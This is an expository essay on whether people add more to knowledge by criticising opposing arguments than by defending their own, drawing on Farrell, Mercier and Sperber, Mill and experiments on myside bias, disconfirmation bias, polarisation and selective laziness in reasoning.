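# Why criticising opposing arguments may yield more knowledge than defending one's own

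## The claim and where it comes from

People who disagree about a question can build a case for their own answer or look for faults in the cases others build. Advice on clear thinking usually tells people to do both, and to judge their own case as strictly as anyone else's. Some psychologists and political theorists doubt that people can follow this advice, because they think people accept weak reasons for what they already believe and search hard for flaws in whatever contradicts it. If they are right, a person may add more to shared knowledge by criticising opponents' arguments than by defending their own.

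### Farrell's claim

*In praise of negativity*, a July 2020 post by the political scientist Henry Farrell (2020) on the group blog Crooked Timber, makes a bold version of the claim. Farrell argued that our criticism of others will on average be closer to the truth than our own original thoughts, which are valuable roughly to the extent that earlier criticism has shaped them. He also thought that people contribute most when they criticise those whose outlook is furthest from their own, because such critics notice weaknesses that neither the author nor the author's allies can see.

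Farrell conceded that people who see the world differently tend to want different things from it, so some of their objections will be irrelevant. In a comment under the post, the economist John Quiggin disagreed with Farrell about what follows from this. He inferred that the most reliably useful critics are people who mostly agree with you, and said this matched his own experience.

Farrell was joining an existing argument. In February 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen had published *How public intellectuals can extend their shelf lives* on the blog Marginal Revolution, a list of tips for writers who want to keep producing good work as they age. The second tip was to avoid criticising other public intellectuals, and to avoid the negative as far as possible. Cowen's reason was that attacking wrongdoers is easy, whereas making the same point constructively forces a writer to keep thinking. Although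 he warned against habitually criticising others, he valued receiving criticism, and his tenth tip was to keep some ornery friends who make intellectual life difficult.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *Is it better to be more positive*, replied to Cowen that criticism takes more effort than praise, not less. Praise needs little support, Gelman argued, while a critic has to show exactly what went wrong. For example, the journalist Stephen Dubner could simply report with approval a finding that linked parents' looks to the sex of their children, but Gelman and a colleague, David Weakliem, had to explain why they did not believe it. That work led them to useful ideas in statistics. A reader objected, rightly it seems, that Gelman was comparing rigorous criticism with casual praise, when the fair comparison is with rigorous praise. Gelman's examples show that audiences demand more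 proof from critics than from admirers, which may well make published criticism more careful, but not that people see other people's errors better than their own. Farrell wanted to defend this last idea, and took it from psychology.

### The argumentative theory of reasoning

The psychology comes from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who set out the argumentative theory of reasoning in an article, *Why do humans reason?* (2011), and developed it in a book, *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They use "reasoning" narrowly, to mean consciously noticing that one statement supports another and judging how strongly. Most inference is not reasoning in this sense, because it happens without any awareness of reasons.

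The traditional view is that humans have the ability to reason because it corrects their intuitions and improves their beliefs. In an interview with Farrell for the politics blog The Monkey Cage, *Most of what you think you know about human reasoning is wrong* (2017), Mercier pointed out that reasoning is badly suited to that purpose. To improve their beliefs, people ought to look for reasons why they might be wrong, but they mostly look for reasons why they are right, and settle for weak ones.

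Mercier and Sperber start instead from the risks of communication. Listeners need to avoid being deceived by liars without missing useful news just because it is unfamiliar. They therefore keep track of whom to trust and check whether a message fits with what they already believe. Neither check helps them accept a true but surprising message from someone they have no special reason to trust. An argument can help, because the speaker starts from things the listener already accepts and shows that the new claim follows from them. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) Mercier gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin tells her to take line B, she may well ignore him. If he says that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans, and both of them are better off. The book adds a second use for reasons, which is to justify one's conduct to people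 deciding whether one would make a good partner.

This account of what reasoning is for implies that the two sides of an exchange should reason differently. A speaker who wants to persuade has no use for reasons that favour the other side. In an interview with New Humanist, Mercier and Sperber compared such a speaker to an advocate, who leaves the prosecution to others. The speaker also has little reason to refine each argument in advance. Mercier imagines Martin and Sarah choosing a flat. Martin prefers the one in Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. Sarah could object that hers would be longer, that she has had the worse commute for years, that the new route runs through unpleasant streets, or that she would travel at rush hour. Preparing for all of these objections would take Martin a good deal of effort. It is easier to wait until she raises one and answer it, for instance by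 pointing out that she goes to work only twice a week.

A listener who accepts poor arguments gets misled, and one who rejects good arguments loses information, so listeners do best to be both demanding and open to persuasion. Mercier concludes that people argue for their own side with little care for the quality of their arguments, but hold other people's arguments to a high standard and accept those that meet it.

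Farrell concluded from this that if people can't correct their own biases by trying harder, they should let others correct them. He contrasted this with the self-improvement programmes, popular on the internet, that aim to train individuals out of bias. Mercier and Sperber had likewise noted that critical thinking courses seem to achieve little.

There is a gap between the theory and the lesson. Writing a criticism is itself a way of producing arguments, and Mercier says that the arguments people produce overwhelmingly support their own view or attack the other person's. He counts both as biased. Mercier and Sperber take the same position when they discuss a 1979 experiment in which people found more fault with a study of the death penalty when its result went against their opinion. The experimenters had asked these people to evaluate the studies, but in Mercier and Sperber's reading they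 were mostly producing rebuttals, because they had already made up their minds.

According to the theory, then, people are objective when they are listening and deciding what to believe. When an interviewer for ProSocial World (2018) asked for evidence of this, Mercier and Sperber pointed to small groups solving problems together, where whoever has the best solution tends to convince the rest. That evidence is about people who let themselves be convinced, whereas Farrell's critic has a side to defend and must somehow judge as objectively as a listener while arguing for it. Farrell did ask for a minimum of good faith in making and receiving criticism, and he warned that he might have misunderstood the book.

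A different and less important doubt here concerns evolution. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, the psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011) allowed that reasoning may have evolved mainly for argument, but held that humans have since used it for reflective thinking and for weighing the consequences of decisions. Farrell could accept this, because his claim depends on how people treat arguments now, not on why reasoning evolved.

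### Mill on negative criticism

The philosopher John Stuart Mill defended criticism on other grounds in 1859, in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty*. He argued that in mathematics all the argument is on one side, but on any subject where people can reasonably differ, the truth depends on a balance between two sets of reasons. In morals, religion and politics, three-quarters of the case for an opinion consists of answering whatever seems to favour rival opinions. Mill concluded that a person who can't answer the other side has no basis for preferring either: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that."

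Mill complained that it was fashionable to look down on "negative logic", meaning criticism that exposes weaknesses in a theory or errors in practice without establishing any positive truth. He agreed that such criticism would be a poor end result, but he thought it could hardly be valued too highly as a means to knowledge. His model was Socrates, whose questions showed people that they did not understand opinions they had merely picked up. Mill wanted to thank anyone who contests a received opinion, because believers would otherwise have to challenge it themselves, with far more effort.

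Mill was less hopeful about the people doing the arguing. He admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, and that they reject a truth all the more violently because an opponent has proclaimed it. He thought the calmer, disinterested bystander was the one who gained. Mill also asked more of critics than Farrell does, because he said they must know the opposing case in its most persuasive form and hear it from people who believe it. His argument does not require critics to be more accurate than advocates. Farrell adds that claim about human psychology, which experiments can test.

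### Three biases

Writers use several overlapping terms for one-sided thinking. Suppose Ruth wants to hire two junior engineers, and her colleague Omar wants to hire one senior engineer for the same money.

Confirmation bias is the broadest term. In *Confirmation Bias*, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson (1998) defines it as looking for and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or expects, or a hypothesis one is considering. Ruth shows it when she asks firms that she knows have done well with junior staff, and when she reads an ambiguous figure on staff turnover as good news for her plan. Nickerson stresses that people are usually selective in this way without realising it. Unlike a lawyer who deliberately builds a one-sided case as part of the job, Ruth believes she is looking into the matter.

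Myside bias is the part of confirmation bias that concerns producing arguments. When Ruth writes a memo, she thinks of the extra help and the fresh ideas, but it doesn't occur to her to mention that somebody will have to supervise two beginners. She may be able to see the point, since Nickerson reports a study in which people could give reasons against their own view once an experimenter asked for them. Some researchers use the term more broadly. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, for example, it also covers how people process and evaluate what they read.

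Ruth shows disconfirmation bias when Omar's memo arrives. It describes a senior engineer who rescued a late project in three months, and she spends the afternoon asking whether the project was nearly finished anyway and whether others did most of the work. She had accepted a similar story about two juniors without questioning it. The psychologists Kari Edwards and Edward Smith introduced the term in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996). They used it to mean that people spend longer examining arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and as a result judge them weaker. In their model, people deliberately search their memory for anything that would undermine such an argument, but don't do this when an argument fits their beliefs.

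In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) test separately for confirmation bias and disconfirmation bias. They look for confirmation bias in which arguments people choose to read, and for disconfirmation bias in how much effort people put into countering the arguments they are shown. Farrell's proposal, in effect, makes use of disconfirmation bias. Ruth will go over Omar's memo more thoroughly than Omar ever did, and the firm can benefit from her scrutiny.

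### What would have to be true

The proposal has a psychological part, a logical part and a social part, and it could fail at any of them.

The psychological part of the claim is that people judge opposing arguments better than their own. For this to hold, Ruth's objections to Omar's memo must be right more often than her reasons for her own plan, not just numerous or severe. One reader of Farrell's post asked whether our supposed talent for detecting nonsense picks out actual lapses or is only a general distrust of what others tell us, which would be a poor way to find the truth. Psychologists distinguish discrimination, the ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, from the response criterion, which is how strong an argument must seem before a person accepts it. Farrell's argument requires disagreement to improve Ruth's discrimination. If disagreement only makes her criterion stricter,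 she will reject Omar's good points along with his bad ones. Some of the most direct evidence comes from experiments on "selective laziness", in which people unknowingly judge their own arguments as if someone else had made them.

The logical part of the claim is that people learn something worth knowing about the question itself when an argument is refuted. Suppose Ruth is right that the late project was nearly finished when the senior engineer arrived. She has defeated Omar's argument, but she hasn't shown that hiring a senior engineer is a bad idea, and there may be excellent reasons for it that Omar left out. Another of Farrell's readers recalled a remark that tearing down is easier than building up. People usually say this against critics, but it implies that critics are more likely to be correct. This is partly because critics commit themselves to less. "This story proves nothing" is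 a much safer statement than "we should hire two juniors". A criticism can be closer to the truth than an original idea and still leave the firm knowing very little about whom to hire. The logical part holds only if defeating an argument changes the probability of its conclusion by a worthwhile amount.

The social part of the claim is that groups and institutions can turn one-sided criticism into knowledge. If Ruth criticises Omar's memo and nobody criticises hers, the firm is left with her bias and wrongly believes it has checked. Both plans need critics, and somebody willing to change their mind has to listen to them. In the interview for The Monkey Cage, Mercier expected reasoning to work best among fewer than about six people who disagree on the point at issue but share some larger goal. When everyone already agrees, they add arguments for their shared view and nobody examines them. Farrell,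 Mercier and Melissa Schwartzberg (2022), in *Analytical Democratic Theory*, argued that groups can solve problems despite their members' biases under the right conditions, and called for research into what those conditions are. They expected trade-offs. For instance, a bigger group brings in more points of view, but its members communicate less well. The philosopher Neil Levy replied to Farrell that the gains go to the intellectual community and not to the person criticised.

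### Who the advice is for

Farrell addressed his advice to public intellectuals, by which he meant anyone who wants to think and argue in public. He excluded politicians. Much public argument aims at persuasion and collective action, where he thought a very different logic applies. He referred readers to the sociologist Max Weber's essays on science and politics as vocations, and to Weber's defence of the party "hack", whose professional duties differ from a scholar's. Politicians constantly criticise their opponents, but they do it to win, so an effective objection serves them as well as an accurate one.

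The line is hard to draw in practice, since Ruth and Omar presumably both want the firm to hire well and would also each like to get their way. Farrell doesn't claim that people who follow the advice benefit from it. Writers build careers by improving their own reputations, while good criticism mostly benefits other people's ideas. He answers that we probably underestimate how much this unrewarded and mostly invisible work contributes.

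## How people treat arguments for and against their own view

Farrell's proposal relies on myside bias and disconfirmation bias. Researchers have found both many times since the late 1970s, but they have had much more trouble showing that these biases push people's opinions further apart.

### Coming up with reasons

The psychologist David Perkins and his colleagues first described myside bias in work that Perkins published in 1985. They asked topical questions of people at every stage from the first year of high school to the fourth year of graduate school, and of adults who had left education years before. The questions had good arguments on both sides and required no special knowledge. The researchers urged people to be thorough and avoided the word "argument" in case it made them defensive. People still wrote little and mostly neglected the side they had not picked. Perkins (2019) reports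 in *Learning to reason* that each extra year of education added only about a tenth of a line of argument.

Perkins wanted to know whether people can't think of arguments for the other side or just don't look for them. He gave 20 high school students up to 15 minutes to list their thoughts on an issue, and told them to show good thinking rather than to persuade anybody. On average, they listed 3.5 arguments for the side they had picked and 0.7 for the other. An interviewer then pressed them for more, using general prompts that gave no hints about the issue. The students produced an average of 4.9 more arguments for the other side, which brought opposing arguments up to 45% of the total.

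When the students chose the two strongest arguments against their own position, an average of 1.55 of the two were ones they had given only after the interviewer pressed them for more. For their own side the figure was only 0.38, because they had thought of their best supporting arguments straight away. A good objection from an opponent is therefore often one that people could have thought of themselves but hadn't. But thinking of objections changed the minds of only three of the 20 students, and most of the others were exactly as confident at the end as at the start.

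Students who scored higher on a short intelligence test gave more arguments for their own side, but no more for the other side. With only 20 students this is only suggestive, although Perkins had evidence from older students that pointed the same way. First-year law students at a prestigious school gave an average of 4.1 arguments for their own side and 0.9 against it, and a year of legal training did not significantly change either number. After two semesters of debate, students in a high school class gave an average of one more argument for their own side and no more for the other, even though debaters have to be ready to argue either.

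A short course that Perkins's team designed did better. Its 16 lessons over four weeks included exercises in finding reasons against one's own position. After the course, the average number of opposing arguments had risen from 1.2 to 2.3. It seems that practice in arguing mainly makes people better advocates, and that they consider the other side when they are taught to.

In *The Skills of Argument* (1991), the psychologist Deanna Kuhn reported that many of the people she interviewed could not supply objections on request, whereas Perkins had found that people could. According to a review by the psychologist Baron (1992), *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn*, she interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 69 about what makes prisoners return to crime, what makes children fail at school and what causes unemployment. She asked for their explanation and their evidence, then what someone who disagreed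 might say, and finally how they would answer that person.

About half of the answers to each kind of question succeeded. People with a college education did better by about 25 percentage points, while age and sex made no difference. Parole officers did no better than anyone else on questions about crime, and teachers did no better on questions about school failure. Only the five philosophy graduate students answered every question successfully. When asked for a rival explanation, some people repeated their own, occasionally in the same words. People's confidence was unrelated to the quality of their evidence.

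Kuhn found that people were generally better at rebutting a rival explanation than at arguing against their own. Some of their rebuttals were sound and applied equally well to the explanation they favoured, but they failed to notice this. For example, someone who thinks broken homes cause reoffending might reject the theory that unemployment causes it because plenty of unemployed ex-prisoners stay out of trouble. They could make the same kind of objection to their own theory.

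Kuhn's interviews may exaggerate the problem. Baron said her questions more or less forced people to adopt a theory and defend it as their own, although he did not think this explained the main results. He also noted that in a real argument the other person supplies the objections, so people who can't think of any alone may still hear them. On the other hand, Kuhn measured what people could do when asked, and people are rarely asked. Rebutting was also easier partly because people were mostly answering opponents they had just made up.

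### Where the one-sidedness comes from

People might write one-sided essays because they read only what they agree with, because they are loyal to their own opinions, or because they think this is how one should argue. Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, tried to separate these explanations. They counted an essay as biased only if it left out the other side altogether, since an advocate can sensibly give more space to their own case. Most experienced writers mention the other side. Of the 35 published opinion pieces the researchers examined, nearly all the longer ones and every *USA Today* editorial included opposing arguments, usually to rebut them. Between half and two thirds of the students in their earlier research had left them out.

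In the first experiment, 86 students at Miami University in Ohio wrote about a proposal to make every student take two years of mathematics, including calculus. The researchers had designed the proposal to be unpopular, and all but two of the students opposed it. The researchers then assigned half the students to argue for it and half against it. Before writing, the students could read 16 short arguments, eight on each side, and take notes.

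Students filtered out opposing arguments when they took notes, not when they chose what to read. They opened about seven of the eight arguments for the other side, only slightly fewer than for their own. Among those with nothing from the other side in their notes, 79% wrote one-sided essays, compared with 35% of the rest. Personal belief did not explain the omissions. Of the students who argued for the requirement they hated, 43% left out the opposing case entirely, against 36% of those who argued for what they believed, and the difference was not statistically significant.

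Wolfe and Britt concluded that many students have a mistaken idea of what a good argument is. Students who ignored the other side were more than twice as likely to mention "facts" when asked what makes an argument good, as if the side with more facts wins. Myside bias should therefore be understood as a tendency to argue one-sidedly for whatever position a person has to defend, even one they think is wrong. This fits Mercier and Sperber's comparison with an advocate, whose bias comes from being given a side to argue.

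A simple instruction made students' essays less one-sided. Wolfe and Britt told some students to read enough to get a balanced understanding of both sides, and told the others to read as much or as little as they liked. In the first group 27.5% of the essays were one-sided, compared with 50% in the second. All of the improvement came from students arguing for their real opinion, of whom 11% wrote one-sided essays with the instruction and 56% without it. Among those defending the requirement, the share was 43% either way. Each of these groups had only about 20 students, so the exact figures are shaky, but the instruction seems to have helped the students one would most want it to help, those arguing for their own opinion.

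More explicit teaching worked less well in a second experiment, in which 84 students wrote with a booklet of arguments for and against the proposal beside them. Some first read a short text that urged them to know the opposition and discussed how to rebut or concede opposing points, but it had no detectable effect. Another text, which told students that argument takes more than facts and didn't mention the other side, increased the use of opposing arguments among students who scored well on law school admission questions (from 45% to 71%) and reduced it among those who scored badly (from 90% to 57%). Wolfe and Britt suspected that this text stopped the weaker students from conceding opposing claims too readily, as if they were established facts.

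### Judging other people's arguments

Mercier and Sperber discuss the best-known experiment on how people judge opposing evidence, a death penalty study that Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They recruited 48 undergraduates who either supported or opposed capital punishment. Each student read about two supposed studies, one indicating that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each study's methods and replies to those criticisms. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. The students also reported that their original views grew stronger as they read, so Lord and colleagues argued that showing the same mixed evidence to two opposed groups can drive them further apart.

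Lord and colleagues suggested that people accept welcome evidence at face value and criticise the rest. Edwards and Smith's model explains how this could happen through a search of memory. For example, a supporter of the death penalty might read that it risks killing innocent people, and that the state should therefore abolish it. Reading the argument automatically brings related material to mind, including the reader's own opinion. Because the argument conflicts with that opinion, the reader starts searching memory, and may find evidence that courts rarely convict the innocent, or separate reasons for keeping the death penalty. The reader would skip this search if the argument were welcome. After searching, the reader judges the argument's strength by combining what the search found with other thoughts about the argument, some of which may be fair.

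Two other accounts were plausible. People may simply have more material in memory that supports their own side, so any search brings up mostly that. Or, as the psychologist Ziva Kunda proposed, they may always look for support for the conclusion they prefer, whichever argument they are reading. Both accounts, like Edwards and Smith's model, predict one-sided thoughts. But only the model predicts that people will have more thoughts about opposing arguments than about friendly ones. It also predicts that people will take longer to judge opposing arguments, whereas on Kunda's account they should not need longer.

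In one experiment, 54 students at the University of Michigan rated the strength of 14 short arguments, one for and one against on each of seven issues, such as abortion, hiring quotas and hitting children. The students had given their opinions on these issues four to six weeks earlier. The instructions stressed that they should judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether it was true. Even so, on five of the seven issues the students rated opposing arguments about half as strong as arguments for their own view, and took significantly longer to read them. Students with moderate opinions also showed bias in their ratings, but less strongly.

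Afterwards the students had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind. They wrote more about positions they opposed, and the difference was significant on three issues. Most of what they wrote was refutation. Executing murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers were the two exceptions throughout. Edwards and Smith guessed that students cared less about these issues or had heard less about them.

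These results fit the model well, but they are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to use the bias. In the writing task, the students saw only the conclusion of each argument, so they could attack it without finding any fault in the reasoning behind it. Under the model, people can also give an argument a low rating without finding a fault in it. For example, a reader might mark down the argument about innocent people because the death penalty keeps murderers from killing again. That point is relevant to capital punishment, but it does not show anything wrong with the argument.

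In their second experiment, which was about emotion, Edwards and Smith tested 212 students at Brown University on their knowledge of the death penalty. From those with middling scores, they recruited 85 who clearly supported or opposed it. They all read the argument that executing a murderer guarantees that he will not commit another crime. Students who disagreed with its conclusion again thought it much weaker than those who agreed did, and listed an average of 5.2 thoughts about it, compared with 3.5. Both groups knew about the same amount, so a difference in knowledge can't explain these results.

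Strong feelings made the bias worse. Among students who disagreed with the argument, those who felt strongly about the issue rated the argument lower and wrote more refutations than those whose opinions were equally extreme but less emotional. They also repeated themselves far more, although the instructions asked for distinct thoughts. In the first experiment, a typical repetition was to say that gay couples can provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they can provide as much supervision and money. Edwards and Smith suggested that these students were still motivated to object after they had run out of new objections. Someone recruiting critics may therefore find that the most passionate opponent of a view produces a long list of objections with only a few ideas in it.

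Taber and Lodge thought one-sentence arguments were too tame to show how people behave in politics. They took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real campaigners and parties, edited them to similar length and difficulty, and gave them to 126 students at Stony Brook University in one study and 136 in another. To discourage bias, they asked the students to set their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Each student rated four arguments on each side.

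The students who knew most about politics, and those who felt most strongly, clearly favoured their own side's arguments, while the least knowledgeable and least committed mostly did not. On average, students spent a second or two longer reading opposing arguments, a difference that just missed statistical significance. But the knowledgeable and the committed spent a quarter to a half longer on them, and students who were neither spent longer on arguments they agreed with. In the second study, Taber and Lodge also asked students to write down their thoughts. Students wrote far more thoughts about opposing arguments, and nearly all of these were hostile. In some, they brought in new facts or questioned the evidence, but in many they just said they disliked the argument or its conclusion.

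In another part of the experiment, each student could choose eight of 16 hidden arguments to read, each labelled with a source such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns. The more knowledgeable students picked their own side's sources 70 to 75% of the time. Those who opposed stricter gun control read, on average, six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

Together, the two halves of the experiment indicate that the people best equipped to find fault with an opposing argument are also the most inclined to avoid reading it. Wolfe and Britt's students opened nearly everything, but they had only 16 short pages to get through, little else to do and no strong loyalty to a campaign. If Farrell is right that distant critics are the most useful, somebody may have to put opposing arguments in front of them.

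Other studies have not always found that people spend longer reading what they disbelieve. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, cite two experiments with longer one-sided texts in which readers' beliefs rarely predicted how long they spent reading or what they remembered. They also repeat Kunda's warning that more effort need not mean better thinking. (This is Michael Wolfe, not the Christopher Wolfe of the essay experiments.) The extra scrutiny is probably real for short arguments on subjects people care about, but it would be rash to assume that people read whole books by their opponents in the same way.

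### Whether people end up further apart

The claim that mixed evidence polarises people is much weaker than the claim that they judge it unfairly. Lord and colleagues asked students how their opinions had changed, rather than measuring those opinions before and after. Someone who has just spent half an hour defending their view on the death penalty may well feel more certain of it, yet give the same answer as before when asked about it.

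Polarisation follows from the biased ratings only if people revise their views in response to whatever they have just read, although Edwards and Smith called it a logical consequence of those ratings. Someone who has heard both arguments many times can rate one above the other without having any reason to change their view.

Later studies support the distinction. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people judged essays on two controversial issues with substantial bias. On capital punishment, people again reported that their views had become more extreme. But Taber and Lodge list this work among several attempts that failed to find polarisation when researchers measured opinions directly before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, pointed out that studies had combined two kinds of change. Some people start with a moderate opinion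 and become extreme, while others start neutral and arrive at a moderate opinion, which is better described as making up one's mind. They found that the first kind happens, but not often.

Taber and Lodge blamed the failures on dull material and poor measurement. If researchers use a single question with a seven-point scale, people who start at either end can't give a more extreme answer later. Taber and Lodge used six questions and compared each student's score before and after reading. They estimated how far apart students' second scores were for each point between their first scores. A slope of 1 means the spread didn't change, and a slope above 1 means that people moved apart. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments on affirmative action, the slope was 1.27. Students who had judged the arguments most unfairly also polarised, while those who had judged them evenly didn't,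 as one would expect if the unfairness caused the polarisation.

This is the best evidence for polarisation among these studies, but it comes from subgroups of students at one university. Some of the results on gun control, including the slope for the most knowledgeable students, reached significance only at the lenient 10% level. The link with unfair ratings is a correlation, so students whose opinions were hardening for some other reason might have rated the arguments more unfairly as a result. Guess and Coppock (2020) looked for the same kind of backlash in three large survey experiments and found no evidence that people move away from information that contradicts them.

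Most people seem to resist opposing arguments without becoming more extreme in their own views. This is fairly good news for Farrell, because otherwise his critics would do damage every time they published.

### Whether it is irrational

Edwards and Smith end their article by defending the practice of examining one side's arguments more closely than the other's, even though it seems unfair. They credit the defence to the philosopher Patrick Maher. A reader can accept an argument at face value or spend time searching for a flaw, and the search is worthwhile only if there is a good chance of finding one. An argument for an improbable conclusion is more likely to contain a flaw than an argument for a probable one, so it makes sense to check it more closely.

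Suppose Ruth and Omar hear an argument for claim C, that two junior engineers would get more done than one senior engineer. They would hear such an argument with probability 0.8 if C is true and 0.2 if C is false, and the argument contains a flaw exactly when C is false. Before hearing the argument, Omar gives C a 10% chance and Ruth gives it a 90% chance. For Omar, the probability that C is false and he hears the argument is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that C is true and he hears it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Once he has heard it, he should expect a flaw with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. Ruth should expect one with probability 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), which is under 3%.

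If a proper check takes an hour and catching a flaw saves five hours of wasted work, Omar can expect to save almost three and a half hours by checking, and Ruth about eight minutes, so he should check and she shouldn't bother. Both are being fair, because they are applying the same rule to different opinions.

Omar still can't use this calculation to dismiss the argument. Merely hearing it should raise his confidence in C from 10% to 31%, because such arguments turn up more often when C is true. There is also a 31% chance that he will check the argument and find nothing wrong, in which case he has to accept C. Someone who would have kept searching until they found an objection, however good the argument was, has not carried out this kind of check.

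A great deal also depends on the assumption that only false claims have flawed arguments. In real life people often give bad arguments for things that are true. Suppose that half of the arguments that turn up for true claims are flawed as well:

| Confidence in C before hearing the argument | Chance of a flaw if only arguments for false claims are flawed | Chance of a flaw if half the arguments for true claims are flawed too |
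|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 85% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 3% | 51% |

Omar still has more reason to check than Ruth, but Ruth should now expect an hour of checking to save her about two and a half hours, so it is well worth doing. People have less excuse for going easy on their own side when bad arguments for true conclusions are more common. Having a reason to check friendly arguments less often doesn't justify hardly checking them at all.

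Edwards and Smith thought the defence showed that disconfirmation bias can be reasonable, and noted that scientists behave similarly. An experimenter who fails to find a well-established effect checks the procedure for mistakes, but one who finds it moves on to the next study. Edwards and Smith did not think their own participants were wholly rational, however. The defence takes people's starting opinions for granted, but people don't always form opinions about abortion or gay rights by weighing evidence, and it isn't rational to count one objection several times.

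Taber and Lodge accepted that a carefully considered opinion may deserve more trust than a new argument, especially in politics, where the argument often comes from an opponent with an interest in the outcome. They were less willing to excuse people who avoid the other side's arguments, or two camps whose views move further apart after reading the same material. They thought experiments might not be able to settle where scepticism turns into bias.

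The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended selective scrutiny in a 2008 article, *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, even in the hardest case, where people read mixed evidence and become more confident. Suppose a student who believes that the death penalty deters murder reads that murders rose in a state after it introduced the penalty. After thinking hard, she realises that the state also cut its police force that year. She is right to give the result less weight, because how strongly it supports a conclusion depends partly on what else could explain it. The alternative explanation is itself something she ought to take into account, so she now has more evidence than she started with. If a student on the other side finds an alternative explanation for the opposite result, the two end up with different bodies of evidence, and each may be believing what that evidence supports. A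 dogmatist, by contrast, would reject the study unread on the grounds that it must be misleading.

The obvious reply is that Ruth has made her own evidence lopsided. Suppose there are ten arguments for hiring the juniors and ten for hiring the senior engineer, and five on each side have a flaw that anyone who checked would find. Ruth checks the ten for the senior engineer, rejects five, and keeps all ten for the juniors. Omar does the reverse. Both correctly judge every argument they check, but each ends up with ten arguments for their own plan and five for the other.

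Kelly can say that Ruth believes what her evidence supports. But if Ruth remembers which arguments she checked, that is part of her evidence too. Half of the arguments she examined were flawed, so unless she has reason to think her own side argues better, she should expect about five of her own ten to fail as well. She would then regard the two plans as roughly equally well supported. It was fine for her to be tough on Omar's arguments, but she should not have treated the arguments she had not checked as if they had passed.

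Ruth can avoid that mistake by discounting her own arguments, but she still won't know which five are flawed. Omar already knows, because he has gone through all ten.

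## One's own argument judged as if it were another person's

Omar's check helps Ruth only if he can tell her good arguments from her bad ones better than she can. This is hard to test because the arguments people make normally differ from the ones they judge from others. If Ruth rejects more of Omar's arguments than of her own, his may simply be worse.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2015) avoided this problem by having people judge their own arguments while believing that a stranger had written them. Their two experiments are the most direct test so far of the psychological part of Farrell's claim.

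### Choice blindness

The method comes from research on choice blindness, people's apparent failure to notice when someone swaps the outcome of a choice they have just made. In the first such experiment, published in 2005, participants looked at photographs of two faces and picked the more attractive one, and the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) reports that participants spoke up in only 13% of these trials. In most of the rest, they seemed to accept the wrong face and gave reasons for choosing it.

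Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, two of the psychologists behind that experiment, later did the same with moral opinions. A participant might agree that it is wrong to do something that could harm the innocent, and then be shown an answer sheet altered to say they agreed with the opposite. More than half of the participants often missed such reversals and gave detailed arguments for the opinion they had rejected. The effect also occurs when people compare pieces of writing. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then justify their choice, but sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if it were the one they had chosen. They did not object to 91% of these swaps.

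### Two experiments with logic problems

Trouche and colleagues recruited 237 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants solved five short logic problems, picking one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. Each problem left out a premise that everybody knows. For example, a problem might state that a shop sells apples and that none of them are organic, and ask what follows about the shop's fruit. The missing premise is that apples are fruit, and the valid answer is that some of the fruit is not organic. A tempting wrong answer is that none of the fruit is organic.

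The researchers then showed the participants all five problems again. Each problem came with a reminder of the participant's own answer, along with an answer and explanation supposedly from someone else. Participants could change their answers. On four of the problems, the reminder was accurate and the researchers had written the other person's explanation. It supported the valid answer if the participant had been wrong and the most common wrong answer if the participant had been right.

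On the remaining problem, the researchers switched the two answers. Suppose Ruth had answered that none of the fruit is organic, and had explained that the apples aren't. The screen now shows "some of the fruit is not organic" as her answer, and "none of the fruit is organic" as another participant's, with Ruth's own explanation copied word for word. If she keeps the answer presented as hers, she has rejected her own argument. If her original answer had been correct, the researchers would have presented the most common wrong answer as hers and her correct argument as another participant's.

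At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked people whether they had noticed it. In the first experiment 53% said yes, although only about a third of these could identify the problem involved. The researchers left everyone who said yes out of the main analysis, so the remaining participants had very probably believed the argument was someone else's. They also left out a few people who had switched to a third answer. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 174 new participants and an extra stage at the beginning.

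| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Participants in the main analysis | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was invalid | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |
| Rejected it when their answer was valid | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |
| Had the right answer after writing their argument | 41% | 43% |
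| Had the right answer after judging the "stranger's" argument | 62% | 64% |

In both experiments, people rejected more than half of the arguments they had written a few minutes earlier, and they rejected their bad arguments significantly more often than their good ones. Trouche and colleagues call this pattern selective laziness. People accept their own weak arguments when writing them but reject many of the same arguments when they think someone else wrote them.

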